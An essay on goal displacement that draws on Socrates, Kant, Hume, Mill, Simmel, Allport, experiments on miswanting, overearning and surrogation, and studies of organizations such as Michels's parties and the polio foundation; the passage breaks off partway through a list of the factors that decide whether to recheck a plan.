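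Brown and Shaw defend Socrates by explaining what he means by wanting. If a friend scorns a colleague she has cherished for years, we may tell her that she doesn't really think that, meaning that she would take it back if she considered everything else she believes about him. On their reading, Socrates ascribes wants in the same way. A person wants something, in his sense, if it would seem best to her once she had reasoned her way to coherence from the beliefs and desires she already has. She may think something else best at the moment, and Brown and Shaw allow that she desires that too. So on their account, Archelaus is moved by an unreflective desire, and he satisfies it.

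The argument connecting what would seem good on reflection with what is good relies on Socrates' experience of questioning people. He finds that everyone he examines shares a stock of beliefs and desires, and that people give up whatever conflicts with it. After a moment's thought, for example, everyone admits to wanting to live well, and to wanting other things on that condition. If the shared beliefs are true and numerous enough, desires that fit them will be for things that really are good. Later in the dialogue, Socrates identifies the human good with order in the soul. Coherence would then be part of what makes a life good, as well as a guide to it.

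This defense works better for some wants than for others. Archelaus plausibly wants to live well and would admit it. That he wants to act justly is much less plausible, yet Socrates needs this to claim that tyrants do less of what they want than anyone else. Socrates has questioned Polus but has never met Archelaus, and Brown and Shaw accept that only "inductive confidence" supports what he says about strangers. They count this as a strength, because a claim that could turn out false is not just an excuse for telling people what to want. But a single coherent tyrant would refute the claim, and coherence alone gives no reason to think that no such tyrant exists. A man whose love of power conflicts with his scruples can become coherent by dropping the scruples. Socrates can rule this out only by assuming that the shared beliefs are true and that nobody can give them up.

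Barney considers a similar reading, on which the tyrant has a deeper desire that conflicts with the one he acts on. She sees some truth in it, but notes that Socrates does not explicitly attribute conflicting desires to Polus. And if Archelaus really does desire to exile his enemies, it is hard to see why Socrates later calls such injustice involuntary. Barney proposes, more modestly, that when people want what seems good to them, they are trying to get what really is good, much as they try to believe what is true. She cites Socrates' observation in the *Republic* that many people are content with what merely seems just, but nobody is content with what merely seems good. On this reading, Archelaus does desire the killings, but in desiring them he fails in his attempt to get what really is good.

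We do not need a theory of the human good to say that the runner chasing twenty miles a week is not doing what she wants on Sunday. She already says that she wants her health more than anything running could give her, so the standard is her own, and she would acknowledge it if asked. It is much harder to say that Archelaus is not doing what he wants, because he acknowledges no such standard.

### The baker's giant loaf

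Someone can know each of her goals and still be wrong about how they fit together. Kenny, the baker who uses all his flour on a giant loaf and has none left for the cake, makes this mistake. He infers that any way of baking a loaf will serve the display. Suppose he has ten cups of flour, an ordinary loaf takes four, and the cake takes five. He can make the cake if he bakes an ordinary loaf, but not if he bakes the giant one. To notice this, he has to add up the flour that the bread and the cake need, and he won't do that while he is thinking only about bread.

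Another of Ryan Millsap's examples, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what can go wrong if we check only that each step in a plan serves the next. Suppose that whenever we have a reason to do something, we also have some reason to do whatever is necessary or sufficient for it. To adapt the example to Kenny, he has a reason to bake a loaf. If he bakes one, then he either bakes a loaf or burns down the kitchen, so doing one or the other is necessary for baking. But burning down the kitchen is sufficient for doing one or the other, so Kenny has a reason to burn down the kitchen and, by the same steps, a reason to do anything at all. Nobody plans like this, but the example shows why Kenny also has to check each step against the display.

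His mistake would have been harmless if he had had unlimited flour. *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* makes the more general point that people have to rank their aims because their money and materials are limited, and because they each have one life, in which some pursuits become impossible as they age. A lawyer might work late for ten years so that she can afford to spend time with her children. By the time she has the money, they may be fifteen. She was right that time off would cost money, but she overlooked that earning the money would use up the years she wanted to spend with them.

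Neither Kenny nor the lawyer has necessarily displaced a goal. If someone mentions the cake while Kenny is kneading, he will probably curse and divide the dough. But if he realized there would be no cake and still wanted the bigger loaf, even though he cared more about the display, the loaf would have displaced the display as his goal.

### Giving a vague end the wrong content

Kenny at least knows what a finished display would look like, but many of the ends people care about most are vaguer. Kant thought that everyone wants to be happy, but that nobody can say definitely and consistently what he is wishing for. A man who wishes for riches may bring anxiety and envy on himself. If he wishes for knowledge, he may only see more clearly the evils he cannot avoid. A long life might be miserable, and even perfect health can allow excesses that a weaker body would have prevented. He would have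 to be omniscient to be certain of choosing well.

Kant contrasts the pursuit of happiness with geometry. Anyone who wants to bisect a line exactly must draw two intersecting arcs, and both the aim and the method are clear. He thinks the pursuit of happiness has no strict rules, only advice, such as to be frugal and polite, which experience shows to be good for people on average.

Kant worries partly about prediction, since nobody can foresee everything that riches will bring, and partly about the end itself. A woman has to decide what a happy life would be before she can look for the means to it, and she may decide badly.

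Aristotle said that we deliberate about what contributes to ends, not about ends themselves. David Wiggins argues that "what contributes to ends" covers constitutive means, such as a friendship that is part of a good life, as well as causal ones, such as a drug that relieves pain. With the drug, we know what we want before we look for a way to get it. Working out what would count as achieving an end takes practical wisdom more than technical skill. In *Deliberation is of Ends*, Kolnai (1962) also rejected the idea that people reason only about means. He attributed it to Aristotle, but Millgram (1995) observes in *Was Hume a Humean?* that most philosophers would now attribute it to Hume.

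It is less obvious how anyone could be wrong about what an end consists in. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* suggests that it often helps to specify an end more concretely before acting on it, and that a person's other ends bear on how best to do this. Suppose a man wants to be a good father and decides that this means providing for his family. He also wants to know his children, but he works so much that he hardly sees them. He can succeed completely at providing and still discover that he is not the father he wanted to be. His mistake was in how he specified his end, not in how he provided for his family, and a better-paid job would only have delayed his noticing it.

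Sometimes, though, a person's end is too vague for her to be wrong about which specific version of it she wants. If several versions would suit her equally well, choosing one makes the end more definite rather than revealing what it was all along. For example, a student who wants to do something worthwhile might be suited equally well by nursing and teaching, and if she becomes a nurse, she has not made a mistake about what she wanted.

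Henry Richardson defends the view that people can deliberate even about their ultimate ends. He considers the practical objection that people may never think about such ends, which may be philosophers' inventions rather than part of ordinary deliberation. He answers with examples meant to show how such thinking could go. Even if he is right that it can be done, many people probably absorb their idea of a good life from parents and colleagues. A father who never decided for himself that fatherhood meant providing for his family may find it harder to see that he could decide otherwise.

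### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed checking a desire against the facts, instead of against a person's other desires, by asking whether it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant information available from the science and public evidence of her day, at times when it bears on the desire. Nobody tries to influence her with praise, blame or rewards. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise, whatever it is a desire for.

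Brandt expected the treatment to have some effect because he thought people acquire many desires by association and can lose them in a similar way. A woman may want something because of a false belief, or because she generalized from one atypical experience. Her culture may have taught her to want something she has never enjoyed. Or, after a deprived childhood, she may want money far more than she has ever enjoyed having it.

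The test is attractive because it lets us criticize a person's desires without bringing in anyone else's values. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* explains why people look for accounts of this sort. If we posit a list of things that make a life go well, those things may not matter at all to the person living it, whereas getting what we want matters to us.

But thinking vividly about the facts can also destroy good desires. If a man pictured his friends' digestion in enough detail, he might never want to dine with them again, though he was not wrong to enjoy their dinners. Conversely, a fear or craving acquired early enough might survive any amount of information. Brandt accepted that it would then count as rational, which is hard to believe about a compulsion that the person herself hates.

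David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can be represented vividly in more than one way. A surgeon and a former patient might both describe an operation accurately and vividly, and someone might still want it after hearing one description but not after hearing the other. Other critics doubt that anyone could compare whole lives in this way. A woman who first learned what it is like to be famous might no longer be able to appreciate a quiet life that she would otherwise have loved. If the order in which she learns things affects what she wants, complete information would not settle what she really wants.

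The test is most convincing for desires that depend on a definite mistake. The runner would probably stop wanting to run twenty miles if she spent a week looking at scans of her knee. If she still wanted to, Brandt would have to call the desire rational, even if she still said that she ran only for her health. Brown and Shaw's Socrates would instead see an unresolved conflict between her desires.

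### Whether a desire can be mistaken at all

Since Hume blamed the judgement and never the passion, his followers would say that all these people are wrong only in their beliefs, not in their desires. On this view, Archelaus is wrong about what will benefit him, Kenny has overlooked a fact about flour, and the father is wrong about what sort of life would make him content.

Philosophers usually use "Humean" for the view that all practical reasoning is about how to achieve ends that people already have. Millgram argues that Hume himself did not believe in practical reasoning at all. Millgram reconstructs two arguments for this from the *Treatise*. The first is that all reasoning is either mathematical or about matters of fact, and neither kind can produce a decision. The second is that reason is concerned only with truth and falsity, so it can neither oppose nor endorse passions, which represent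 nothing. If these arguments work, they rule out reasoning from ends to means as well as reasoning about ends.

Millgram illustrates the result with a man who wants a persimmon because he expects it to taste delicious. When he learns that it is unripe and will taste chalky, he will probably stop wanting it, because that is how people are made. But on Millgram's reading of Hume, he makes no mistake if he still wants it. He also makes no mistake if he still wants to go to the market after remembering that it has no ripe persimmons. Hume could not call him irrational even if he wanted a persimmon, knew that there was one on top of the refrigerator, and felt no inclination to fetch it.

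So Hume does not give much support to the view that people can be irrational about means but never about ends. Millgram also thinks that Hume's arguments depend on a theory of mind that hardly anyone now accepts. Hume thought that ideas were something like pictures, and that two ideas of the same thing could differ only in vividness. For him, a belief is more vivid than a daydream, and a memory is more vivid than a belief. Desire has no place on this scale, because making a belief more vivid does not turn it into a desire. Hume therefore had to treat desires as states that do not represent anything. He later admitted that ideas can differ in other ways, and Millgram finds that one of his later arguments sounds more like what people now call Humean.

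Not everyone accepts Millgram's reading, but Hume's view also faces a difficulty that does not depend on it. In an example from John Broome, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He seems clearly irrational, yet he has no false beliefs. Hume would have to say either that this could never happen or that it is not irrational.

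Humeans can still agree that people are sometimes wrong about what they want, because people can have false beliefs about their own desires and about what would satisfy them. The father who thought he would be content to provide for children he rarely saw could have found out earlier that he was wrong. We would give him much the same advice whether we called his desire mistaken or only his belief about it.

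### What choices reveal

Many economists are wary of mistaken wants because they can observe what people choose but not what they desire. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behavior based on people's choices rather than on assumptions about their minds. If a shopper buys tea when she could have bought coffee for the same money, she reveals that she prefers tea. The theory requires her to be consistent, so she must not buy coffee on another day when she could still have had the tea. An economist who observes enough choices like these can work out how she ranks her options without asking her.

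If a preference is just a pattern of choices, nobody can consistently choose what she does not prefer. A runner who goes out every Sunday on a swollen knee is choosing consistently, so on this view she must prefer running to resting. Mises reached much the same conclusion from his definition of action.

However, we can infer a person's preferences from her choices only if we know what she believes. Williams's drinker, who mixed petrol with tonic because she thought the petrol was gin, did not reveal a preference for petrol. What the runner does on Sundays also fits more than one set of preferences, but her choices in other situations could tell us more. She might stay at home when a friend mentions her knee, or pay for an app that locks her mileage log whenever the knee swells. Either choice would be evidence that she cares more about her knee than her behaviour on Sundays suggests.

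The economists are right that anyone who claims to know what another person really wants should be able to support the claim with something that person does or would do. The runner's appointments with her physiotherapist are evidence of this kind. Socrates' claim that Archelaus wants to act justly has much weaker support, since Archelaus has shown no sign of wanting to.

### Mispredicting satisfaction

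People often want things because they expect to enjoy having them. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson use the word "miswanting" for wanting something that one will not like. Barney also uses the word, for cases ranging from the diner's salt to the tyrant's crimes, but Gilbert and Wilson can identify miswanting without a theory of what is really good, by comparing how people expect to feel in a situation with how people in that situation say they feel.

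In a 1998 study, Gilbert, Wilson and three colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be if they got tenure and how happy they would be if they were denied it. They also asked people who had already been through the decision how happy they were now. The assistant professors expected the decision to make a large difference to their happiness for the first five years and much less difference in the five years after that. But among people who had learned the result within the past five years, those who had tenure were not reliably happier than those who did not.

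Gilbert and Wilson attribute such results partly to people underestimating how good they are at making the best of things. For example, a professor who loses her post may decide within months that she never liked the department. But their study did not follow the same people over time, so the professors the university turned down may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their happiness. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference.

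Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert later found a similar error at a university that assigned students to houses at random, so the desirable houses were unlikely to have different sorts of students. Students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but a year later the two groups were about equally happy. The students had thought too much about the buildings and their location and too little about the people they would live with.

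In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that part of this effect comes from how researchers ask their questions. A student asked how she will feel after failing an exam will probably imagine herself thinking about the exam. When she is later asked how she feels in general, with no mention of the exam, she may be thinking about something else. Levine and her colleagues asked people to predict and then report both how they felt about an event and how they felt in general. One study used an election and another used an exam grade. People accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event. They overestimated its effect only when asked about their feelings in general, and most people misread that question as one about the event. When the researchers made the question clearer, people overestimated less. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the critics had overlooked direct evidence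 that people exaggerate their future feelings, so the size of the error is still unclear.

People may make the same mistake outside the laboratory. A woman deciding whether to spend six years working for tenure needs to know how happy she would be once she had it, even though she would spend most of that time thinking about other things. If she instead imagines how pleased she would be whenever she thought about tenure, she has misread her question, much as Levine's participants misread theirs.

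Even a large error of this kind would not show that assistant professors are wrong to want tenure. Some want it so they can continue their research, and those who get to do so have what they wanted even if they are no happier than colleagues who left. One way to find out why assistant professors want tenure would be to show them the results of the 1998 study. Those who wanted it mainly because they expected it to make them happy should then want it less, if they believe the results.

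## How a means comes to be wanted for its own sake

An assistant professor may want tenure because she expects it to make her happy, or because it would let her continue her research. After six years of working towards it, she may also want it for its own sake, as some people want money they will never spend. Philosophers and psychologists who have tried to explain this change agree that the person first wanted the thing as a means, but disagree about what keeps her wanting it. The change is goal displacement only if she still has the original end and sacrifices it to the means.

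### Money and pebbles

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), uses association to explain why people come to want a means for its own sake. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since it is worth only what it will buy. But people get so many pleasures through money that they come to connect it with pleasure and want it for itself. Mill's evidence is that people often want to have money more than they want to use it, and that their desire to have it keeps growing as they lose interest in what it could buy. He thinks power and fame work in much the same way, although each also gives a little pleasure directly.

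Mill defends the view that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, and misers look like counterexamples because they want money for its own sake. He replies that money has become part of the miser's happiness, as music is part of a music lover's. He welcomes this kind of change, because life would have few sources of happiness if things we were once indifferent to could never become pleasures. People first value virtue for the pleasure it brings and the pain it prevents, and then some come to love it for itself. Mill wants to encourage this love of virtue as far as possible, but he accepts the love of money, power and fame only up to the point where it does more harm than good to the general happiness.

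So on Mill's account, the same process produces the miser and the saint, and we have to judge the result by its effects. For goal displacement, the effects that matter are those on the person's own ends. An old man who enjoys counting his savings and wants little else is not making a mistake. But a man who saved for a comfortable old age is making one if he now sits in an unheated room, wishing he were warm, because he cannot bear to see the balance fall.

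G. E. Moore rejects Mill's account in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He points out that Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Coins are neither, so it is absurd to call them part of anyone's happiness. Mill could answer that the miser's happiness includes the pleasure of having the coins rather than the coins themselves. But then the miser seems to want the coins as a means to that pleasure, and Mill had said that he wants them for themselves. Moore also accuses Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable. The same complaint applies to anyone who would excuse a displaced goal because the agent now wants it for its own sake, since her wanting it does not show that it is worth what she gives up for it.

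A person can also value something neither as a means nor as a final end. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a scarf from a friend. Its owner values it as a token of the friendship. She doesn't value it for its usefulness, since she rarely wears it and has warmer ones, or as an ultimate end. The runner who aims to run twenty miles a week might likewise value her mileage log as a sign that she looks after herself. To an observer, she would seem to want the miles for their own sake. But if she values them only as a sign of looking after herself, they should lose their appeal once she realizes that they are hurting her.

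Mill adds that people can pursue a thing from habit, without any pleasure in it. The will starts as an offshoot of desire but can become independent of it, so that "we often desire it only because we will it." Such a habit may serve a person's general intentions, as in someone of settled virtue, or go against what she would choose on reflection. If association explains the runner's Sunday runs, she should feel pleased when she writes twenty in her log, but if habit explains them, she may feel nothing in particular and still go out the following week.

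### Attention to the next step

Georg Simmel, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1978; first published in German in 1900), agrees that value spreads from one thing to whatever is connected with it. A whole family shares in the honor or disgrace of one member, and readers overrate the minor works of a great poet. He also offers an explanation specific to means. People have limited mental energy, and thinking about a distant end uses some of what they need for the next step. They do best, he says, to "treat the means as if it were the end itself". Having to keep the whole series of purposes in mind at every step would cripple us, and we would lose interest in a step if we kept noticing how little it mattered in itself.

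Simmel thinks that a purpose can guide an action without the person thinking about it, because the energy that started the action continues throughout it. This seems right about a woman walking to the station, who does not have to remind herself at every corner that she is catching a train. But the purpose guides her well only while the facts stay roughly as they were when she set out. If the trains have stopped running, she will keep walking until something makes her think about them. In the same way, the runner's concern for her health still shapes her week, but through a target that she set before her injury.

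For Mill, then, the means takes on the appeal of the end, while for Simmel the person forgets the end. Simmel's account seems to fit the runner better, since on Sunday afternoon she is subtracting sixteen from twenty and need not love running. If he is right about her, reminding her of the end should be enough to change her plans.

Simmel expects people to lose sight of their ends more often as life becomes more complicated. With more technology and a finer division of labor, more steps lie between a person's work and anything she wants for itself. She also takes over many of her purposes from customs whose original point nobody asks about. He says the ancient Greeks used money mostly to buy things to consume, so it stayed close to their ends. In a modern economy, money mostly serves production, which puts it much further from people's ends. This is a broad historical sketch, and Simmel does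 not try to measure how much the Greeks cared about money.

Money is Simmel's extreme case because it is a tool with no particular purpose. Even an ordinary tool outlasts any one use, and its owner may think of new uses for it. Money can buy almost anything, now or later, so Simmel reckons that a sum of money is worth as much as any object it could buy, plus the value of being free to choose among all the others. Someone who spends the money gives up that freedom. This gives the miser a reason not to spend, but a weak one, because the freedom to choose is worth little to someone who will never use it.

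The miser's end also protects him from disappointment. *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money* (Waggish, 2017) quotes passages in which Simmel compares the miser's love of money to our feelings for someone we admire, whose mere existence makes us happy. Most things turn out differently from what we expected once we own them. Money has no qualities that could surprise us, so a man who wants only to own it gets exactly what he wanted. An assistant professor who gets tenure might find after a year that she is no happier and start to wonder why she wanted it, but the miser has no such disappointment to make him question his desire for money.

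Simmel even doubts that means and ends can be firmly separated, because whenever we reach a goal, we start to treat it as a step towards another. He concludes that treating a means as an end is generally less irrational than it looks, although he grants that particular cases remain irrational. The runner's case can be one of these even if Simmel is right that no end is final. Health may itself be a means to something further, but she still wanted to run the miles for the sake of her health.

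### Motives that outlive their origin

Hans Vaihinger, a German philosopher influenced by Darwin, proposed the Law of Preponderance of the Means over the End. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger* explains, the law is that means often develop further than their purpose requires. His main example is thinking. He held that it evolved to help organisms predict events and stay alive, but people now use it for fundamental physics, which they don't need for survival. He also thought that once thinking is separated from its original purpose, it leads to problems it cannot solve.

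This law does not explain why anyone would want a means that has outgrown its purpose. Such growth need not harm the purpose, and physics is no worse for being unnecessary to survival. But the growth may give a person more to become attached to. A runner who wants to be fit needs little more than shoes. If after three years she also has a heart-rate monitor, a spreadsheet and 150 weekly totals, she has many more things to attend to besides her health.

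The psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that an adult's motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, much as a tree no longer draws nourishment from its seed. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may become a rich banker and still crave the sea. A musician who began practicing because a cruel remark stung her may now be immune to such remarks and love her instrument more than anything. A good workman can't bear to do a careless job, even when careful work costs him money. A student who chose a course because it met at a convenient hour may stay with the subject for life.

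Allport supports these everyday cases with research. Workers who speed up for a bonus keep up the pace after the bonus ends. A single shock may leave a person with a lifelong phobia, and finding out how it began often fails to cure it. Rats that learned a task when hungry will still perform it when full. People interrupted during an experiment tend to return to the task, even against some opposition, and Allport adds that they remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. In a 2025 meta-analysis, *Interruption, recall and resumption*, Ghibellini and Meier found that people do tend to resume interrupted tasks, but found no general memory advantage for unfinished ones. Allport's argument depends mainly on the tendency to resume, because he claims that a task can create its own motive once a person has begun it.

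Many psychologists of Allport's time would have said that the old motive was still there. William McDougall traced adult interests to a small number of instincts, and Freud traced them largely to sex. On a view like theirs, the musician may still be trying to silence her critics, even though she no longer has any. Allport infers that the old motive has gone from the fact that her circumstances no longer call for it, but people often go on feeling a need after they have met it. A rich man who grew up poor may still fear poverty. The sailor may also have got company and adventure from the sea, as well as his wages. If those are what he misses, he wanted them all along, and no means has become an end.

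Allport answers that psychologists disagree about which instincts are basic, and that no short list seems to account for the variety of things people want. That is a fair complaint about the lists, but it does not show that any particular sailor has acquired a new motive. The best evidence would be a person who keeps up an activity even when it defeats the motive supposedly behind it. Allport mentions a businessman, long financially secure, who works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of his plans. Fear of poverty does not easily explain this, though a frightened man might misjudge the risks.

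McDougall also objected that if practice could turn a means into a motive, our most practiced skills should drive us most strongly, yet people rarely walk or get dressed for its own sake. Allport accepted this and narrowed his claim to skills and tasks that are still incomplete. A child who is learning to dress enjoys doing it, and a new driver looks for excuses to drive, but once either skill is automatic, people use it only as a means. Art and science hold people's interest for life because nobody ever finishes them. A weekly mileage target may hold a runner's interest in a similar way, because she completes it every Sunday and starts again from zero on Monday.

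Most of the people Allport describes are not making a mistake. The banker no longer needs a sailor's wages, so he loses nothing by longing for the sea. The businessman is making a mistake if he still wants the security and comfort he first went to work for, because he is destroying both.

### Points and chocolates

Mill and Allport relied mainly on observation, and they could not take the means away to see what people would do without it. Christopher Hsee and his colleagues came close to doing this in the laboratory. *Medium maximization* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) defines a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. The token has no value in itself, but people can trade it for something they want.

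AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which one group of students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and the vanilla. A second group faced the same choice, but the six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. Students with 50 to 99 points could get vanilla, and those with 100 could get pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task.

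The points could not buy anything else, so both groups were choosing between the same two combinations of work and ice cream. Hsee and colleagues explain the difference by an "illusion of advantage". A hundred points looks better than sixty, and students who compare the points may not go on to compare the ice creams. Alternatively, students may have taken the higher price as a sign of better ice cream, in which case they were still thinking about their end but reasoning badly about it. This would not explain the choice of any students who took the longer task but still preferred vanilla. In either case, the effect appeared within a few minutes, so it does not require the years of association that Mill describes.

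Hsee and colleagues describe two other illusions. Points can make an uncertain reward look certain, for example if a student is guaranteed a hundred points that buy only a lottery ticket. They can also hide diminishing returns. Suppose each hour of work earns ten points, but the second hundred points improves the prize much less than the first. Someone watching her points sees steady progress, even though her later hours improve the prize less. The runner's log might mislead her in the same way, because the twentieth mile adds as much to the log as the first but probably does much less for her health.

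A later series of experiments tested whether people go on earning when they already have more than they can use. Someone who works long hours may have a good reason, such as saving for retirement or for her children. Hsee's team tried to remove all such reasons so that any excess earning would be plain, according to Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*. In the description that Bownds (2013) quotes, each participant sat at a computer wearing headphones for two five-minute periods. In the first, she could listen to pleasant music or press a key to interrupt it with a harsh noise. After a certain number of noises, such as twenty, she earned a chocolate. She could eat her chocolates only in the second period, and had to leave behind any she did not finish.

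HuffPost reports that participants who earned chocolates at a high rate predicted they would eat 3.75 on average, but earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. Each chocolate required listening to twenty noises, so they listened to about 130 noises for chocolates they did not eat. Participants who earned at a low rate ended up with fewer chocolates than they expected to be able to eat, but both groups listened to noise for about the same time. If people had been working towards the number of chocolates they wanted, the high earners would have stopped much sooner. *Overearning*, the paper that reports the experiments, concludes that people tend to work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

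The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes another version, in which some participants learned after earning twelve chocolates that they had reached a limit. They listened to less noise than those without a limit and rated themselves happier, so the participants probably did not enjoy the work. The paper also reports that people accumulated less when the researchers prompted them to consider the consequences of their earnings. This result supports Simmel's explanation better than Mill's. If the chocolates had become part of these people's happiness, a prompt should not have made much difference, but it could help people who had stopped thinking about what the chocolates were for.

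The experiments are stronger evidence that people earn too much in this situation than in ordinary life. Outside the laboratory, people can usually save what they earn, so a habit of earning while they can is often sensible. The participants may have brought this habit into a room where chocolates were worthless after ten minutes. We can also infer little about a career from five minutes of noise. But the experiments do show that people can pursue a means well after it stops being useful, without ever having become fond of it.

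### Measures that stand in for a strategy

Managers face a similar problem because they cannot observe many of the things they care about. A company that wants loyal customers may measure loyalty with a satisfaction survey. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) call it "surrogation" when managers lose sight of the strategy and act as though the measure were the thing it stands for. Such a manager might press customers for high scores and think she was making them loyal.

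*Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports an earlier pair of experiments in which managers were less prone to surrogation when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategy instead of just one. One likely reason is that a manager who sees her survey scores rise while repeat purchases fall has to think about what both were meant to measure. In 2013 the same researchers found that managers who had helped to select the strategy were also less prone to surrogation.

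Pay makes these results harder to interpret. A manager who is paid for survey scores may pursue them for the money, with no confusion about what they measure. She would then be serving her own ends well, and whoever designed her pay would have made the mistake. But *Surrogation*, a seminar paper at the Erasmus Research Institute of Management, reports that managers treat a measure as the strategy even when their pay does not depend on it, simply because the measure is there. It also reports support for the theory that people find it easier to think about the measure than about the strategy, which is close to what Simmel believed about means in general.

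Confusion and self-interest are harder to separate in a real company. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted lasting relationships with its customers, and for years its managers pushed staff to sell each household eight products. The bank later estimated that employees had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. A clerk who feared for her job could open a fake account without believing that it was a relationship. An executive who saw the number of accounts rise and concluded that customers were growing closer to the bank would be a better example of surrogation.

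### Parties, officials and a polio charity

Sociologists studied goal displacement in organizations long before anyone studied surrogation in the laboratory. Simmel noticed that lasting associations tend to acquire purposes their founders never had in mind, as when a dynasty uses an army against its own subjects. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels went further. He argued that Europe's socialist parties, and the German Social Democrats in particular, had organized to transform society but had come to care more about preserving the organization.

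According to Michels, a mass party cannot act without an organization, and an organization needs full-time officials. The officials learn skills that ordinary members lack, and they control the party's newspapers and funds, so the members come to depend on them. Many officials are former manual workers who would find it hard to go back to the factory. They become cautious, because a bold policy might lead the state to ban the party, and they would then lose their posts. In this way, he argued, the organization turns from a means into an end. Three years later, the party's deputies in the German parliament voted to fund the war, and many readers saw this as confirmation of his argument. But some deputies believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, so the vote does not show that they were protecting the organization.

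Robert Merton described a similar change in individual officials in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly. They then come to treat the rules as absolute and not as serving a purpose, so they cannot adapt to cases the rule makers did not foresee. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with the American explorer Richard Byrd. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship as a member of an American expedition.

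It is not obvious that a group can be wrong about its own end in the way a person can. We might identify a party's end with the purpose its founders wrote down, but a party can sincerely change its program, just as a person can change her mind. We might instead identify it with what the members now want. Suppose the members want socialism and the officials want to keep their salaries. The cautious policy serves the officials, and the members oppose it or do not notice it. Nobody in the party has confused a means with an end. The party fails to achieve its stated goal because its members and officials have conflicting interests, even though it looks like a single mistaken agent.

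The same explanation might cover Merton's officials, as he partly recognized. They depend on regular promotion and a pension, and bending a rule risks both. To find goal displacement in an organization, we need people who share its purpose, would gain nothing by neglecting it, and are still guided by something else. The bureau's official may be such a person if he wanted to admit good citizens, risked nothing by asking his superiors for an exception, and never thought of asking. Managers have been found to confuse measures with strategies even when their pay is not at stake, which makes it more plausible that such officials exist. But self-interest is enough to explain everything Michels describes.

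A group may also be able to make a mistake that none of its members makes alone. For example, every volunteer at a charity might privately doubt that the annual dinner still raises money, but assume that the others have checked. The charity would then keep holding the dinner, although its members all want to help the sick and none cares about dinners. It seems reasonable to call this the charity's mistake, because the charity has a way of making decisions, and those decisions defeat an end that all its members share.

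An organization can outlive its goal without having displaced it. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It raised money through a large network of volunteers and helped pay for Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. In *The Volunteers* (1957), a study of this network, David Sills argued that an organization that has achieved its goal can take up a new one. He called this a succession of goals and expected it to happen at the Foundation, which turned to birth defects and arthritis in 1958.

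The Foundation had thousands of experienced volunteers, and if they had joined to help sick children, sending them home would have been wasteful. The Foundation would have displaced its goal if it had kept raising money for empty polio wards. Perhaps the staff also wanted to keep their jobs, but their motives matter less here than whether the new work served something the volunteers already cared about.

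### When it is reasonable to treat a means as an end

Simmel's point about mental energy is also a defense of people who lose sight of their ends. A woman who asked before every run whether running was still the best way to stay healthy would waste a lot of time, and on wet mornings she would probably decide that it was not. Michael Bratman similarly argues that plans are useful partly because we do not reconsider them whenever we could. A habit of leaving plans alone can therefore be rational, even though it sometimes leads us to keep a bad one.

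Mill defends the love of virtue on similar grounds. He thinks people should love virtue for itself, even in a case where it does not produce the benefits that make it a virtue. Feelings of pleasure and pain are too unsteady to guarantee good conduct, and others need to be able to rely on us. Someone who values honesty for itself is much more trustworthy than someone who tells the truth only after calculating that it would be beneficial. The person who values honesty for itself also serves its original purpose better than he could by aiming at that purpose directly.

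In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), Harry Frankfurt goes further and argues that having final ends is itself useful. We usually think that means get their value from ends, as a tool is valuable because of what we make with it. Frankfurt thinks that ends also get value from means, because people need something worthwhile to do, and without final ends they would have no purposeful activity and their lives would be empty. Someone choosing an end should therefore consider what her life would be like while pursuing it, as well as how good it would be to achieve it. A runner could reasonably choose a weekly target because it gets her out of the house and gives her week structure.

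A person can take up an activity because it is useful and, through association and habit, come to want it for its own sake. She can therefore acquire a final end because it would be useful to have one, even if she cannot adopt it at will, just as she cannot believe that it is raining because someone has offered her money to believe it. Frankfurt's argument does not support any particular end. If the runner needs a number to aim for, she could count lengths in a swimming pool.

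These arguments defend a policy of not thinking about the primary goal most of the time. Whether the policy is worth keeping depends on three things:

- *p*, the chance that the secondary goal no longer serves the primary one;
- *L*, the harm that the agent would avoid by finding this out now;
- *c*, the cost of checking, including the risk that she will talk herself out of a good plan.

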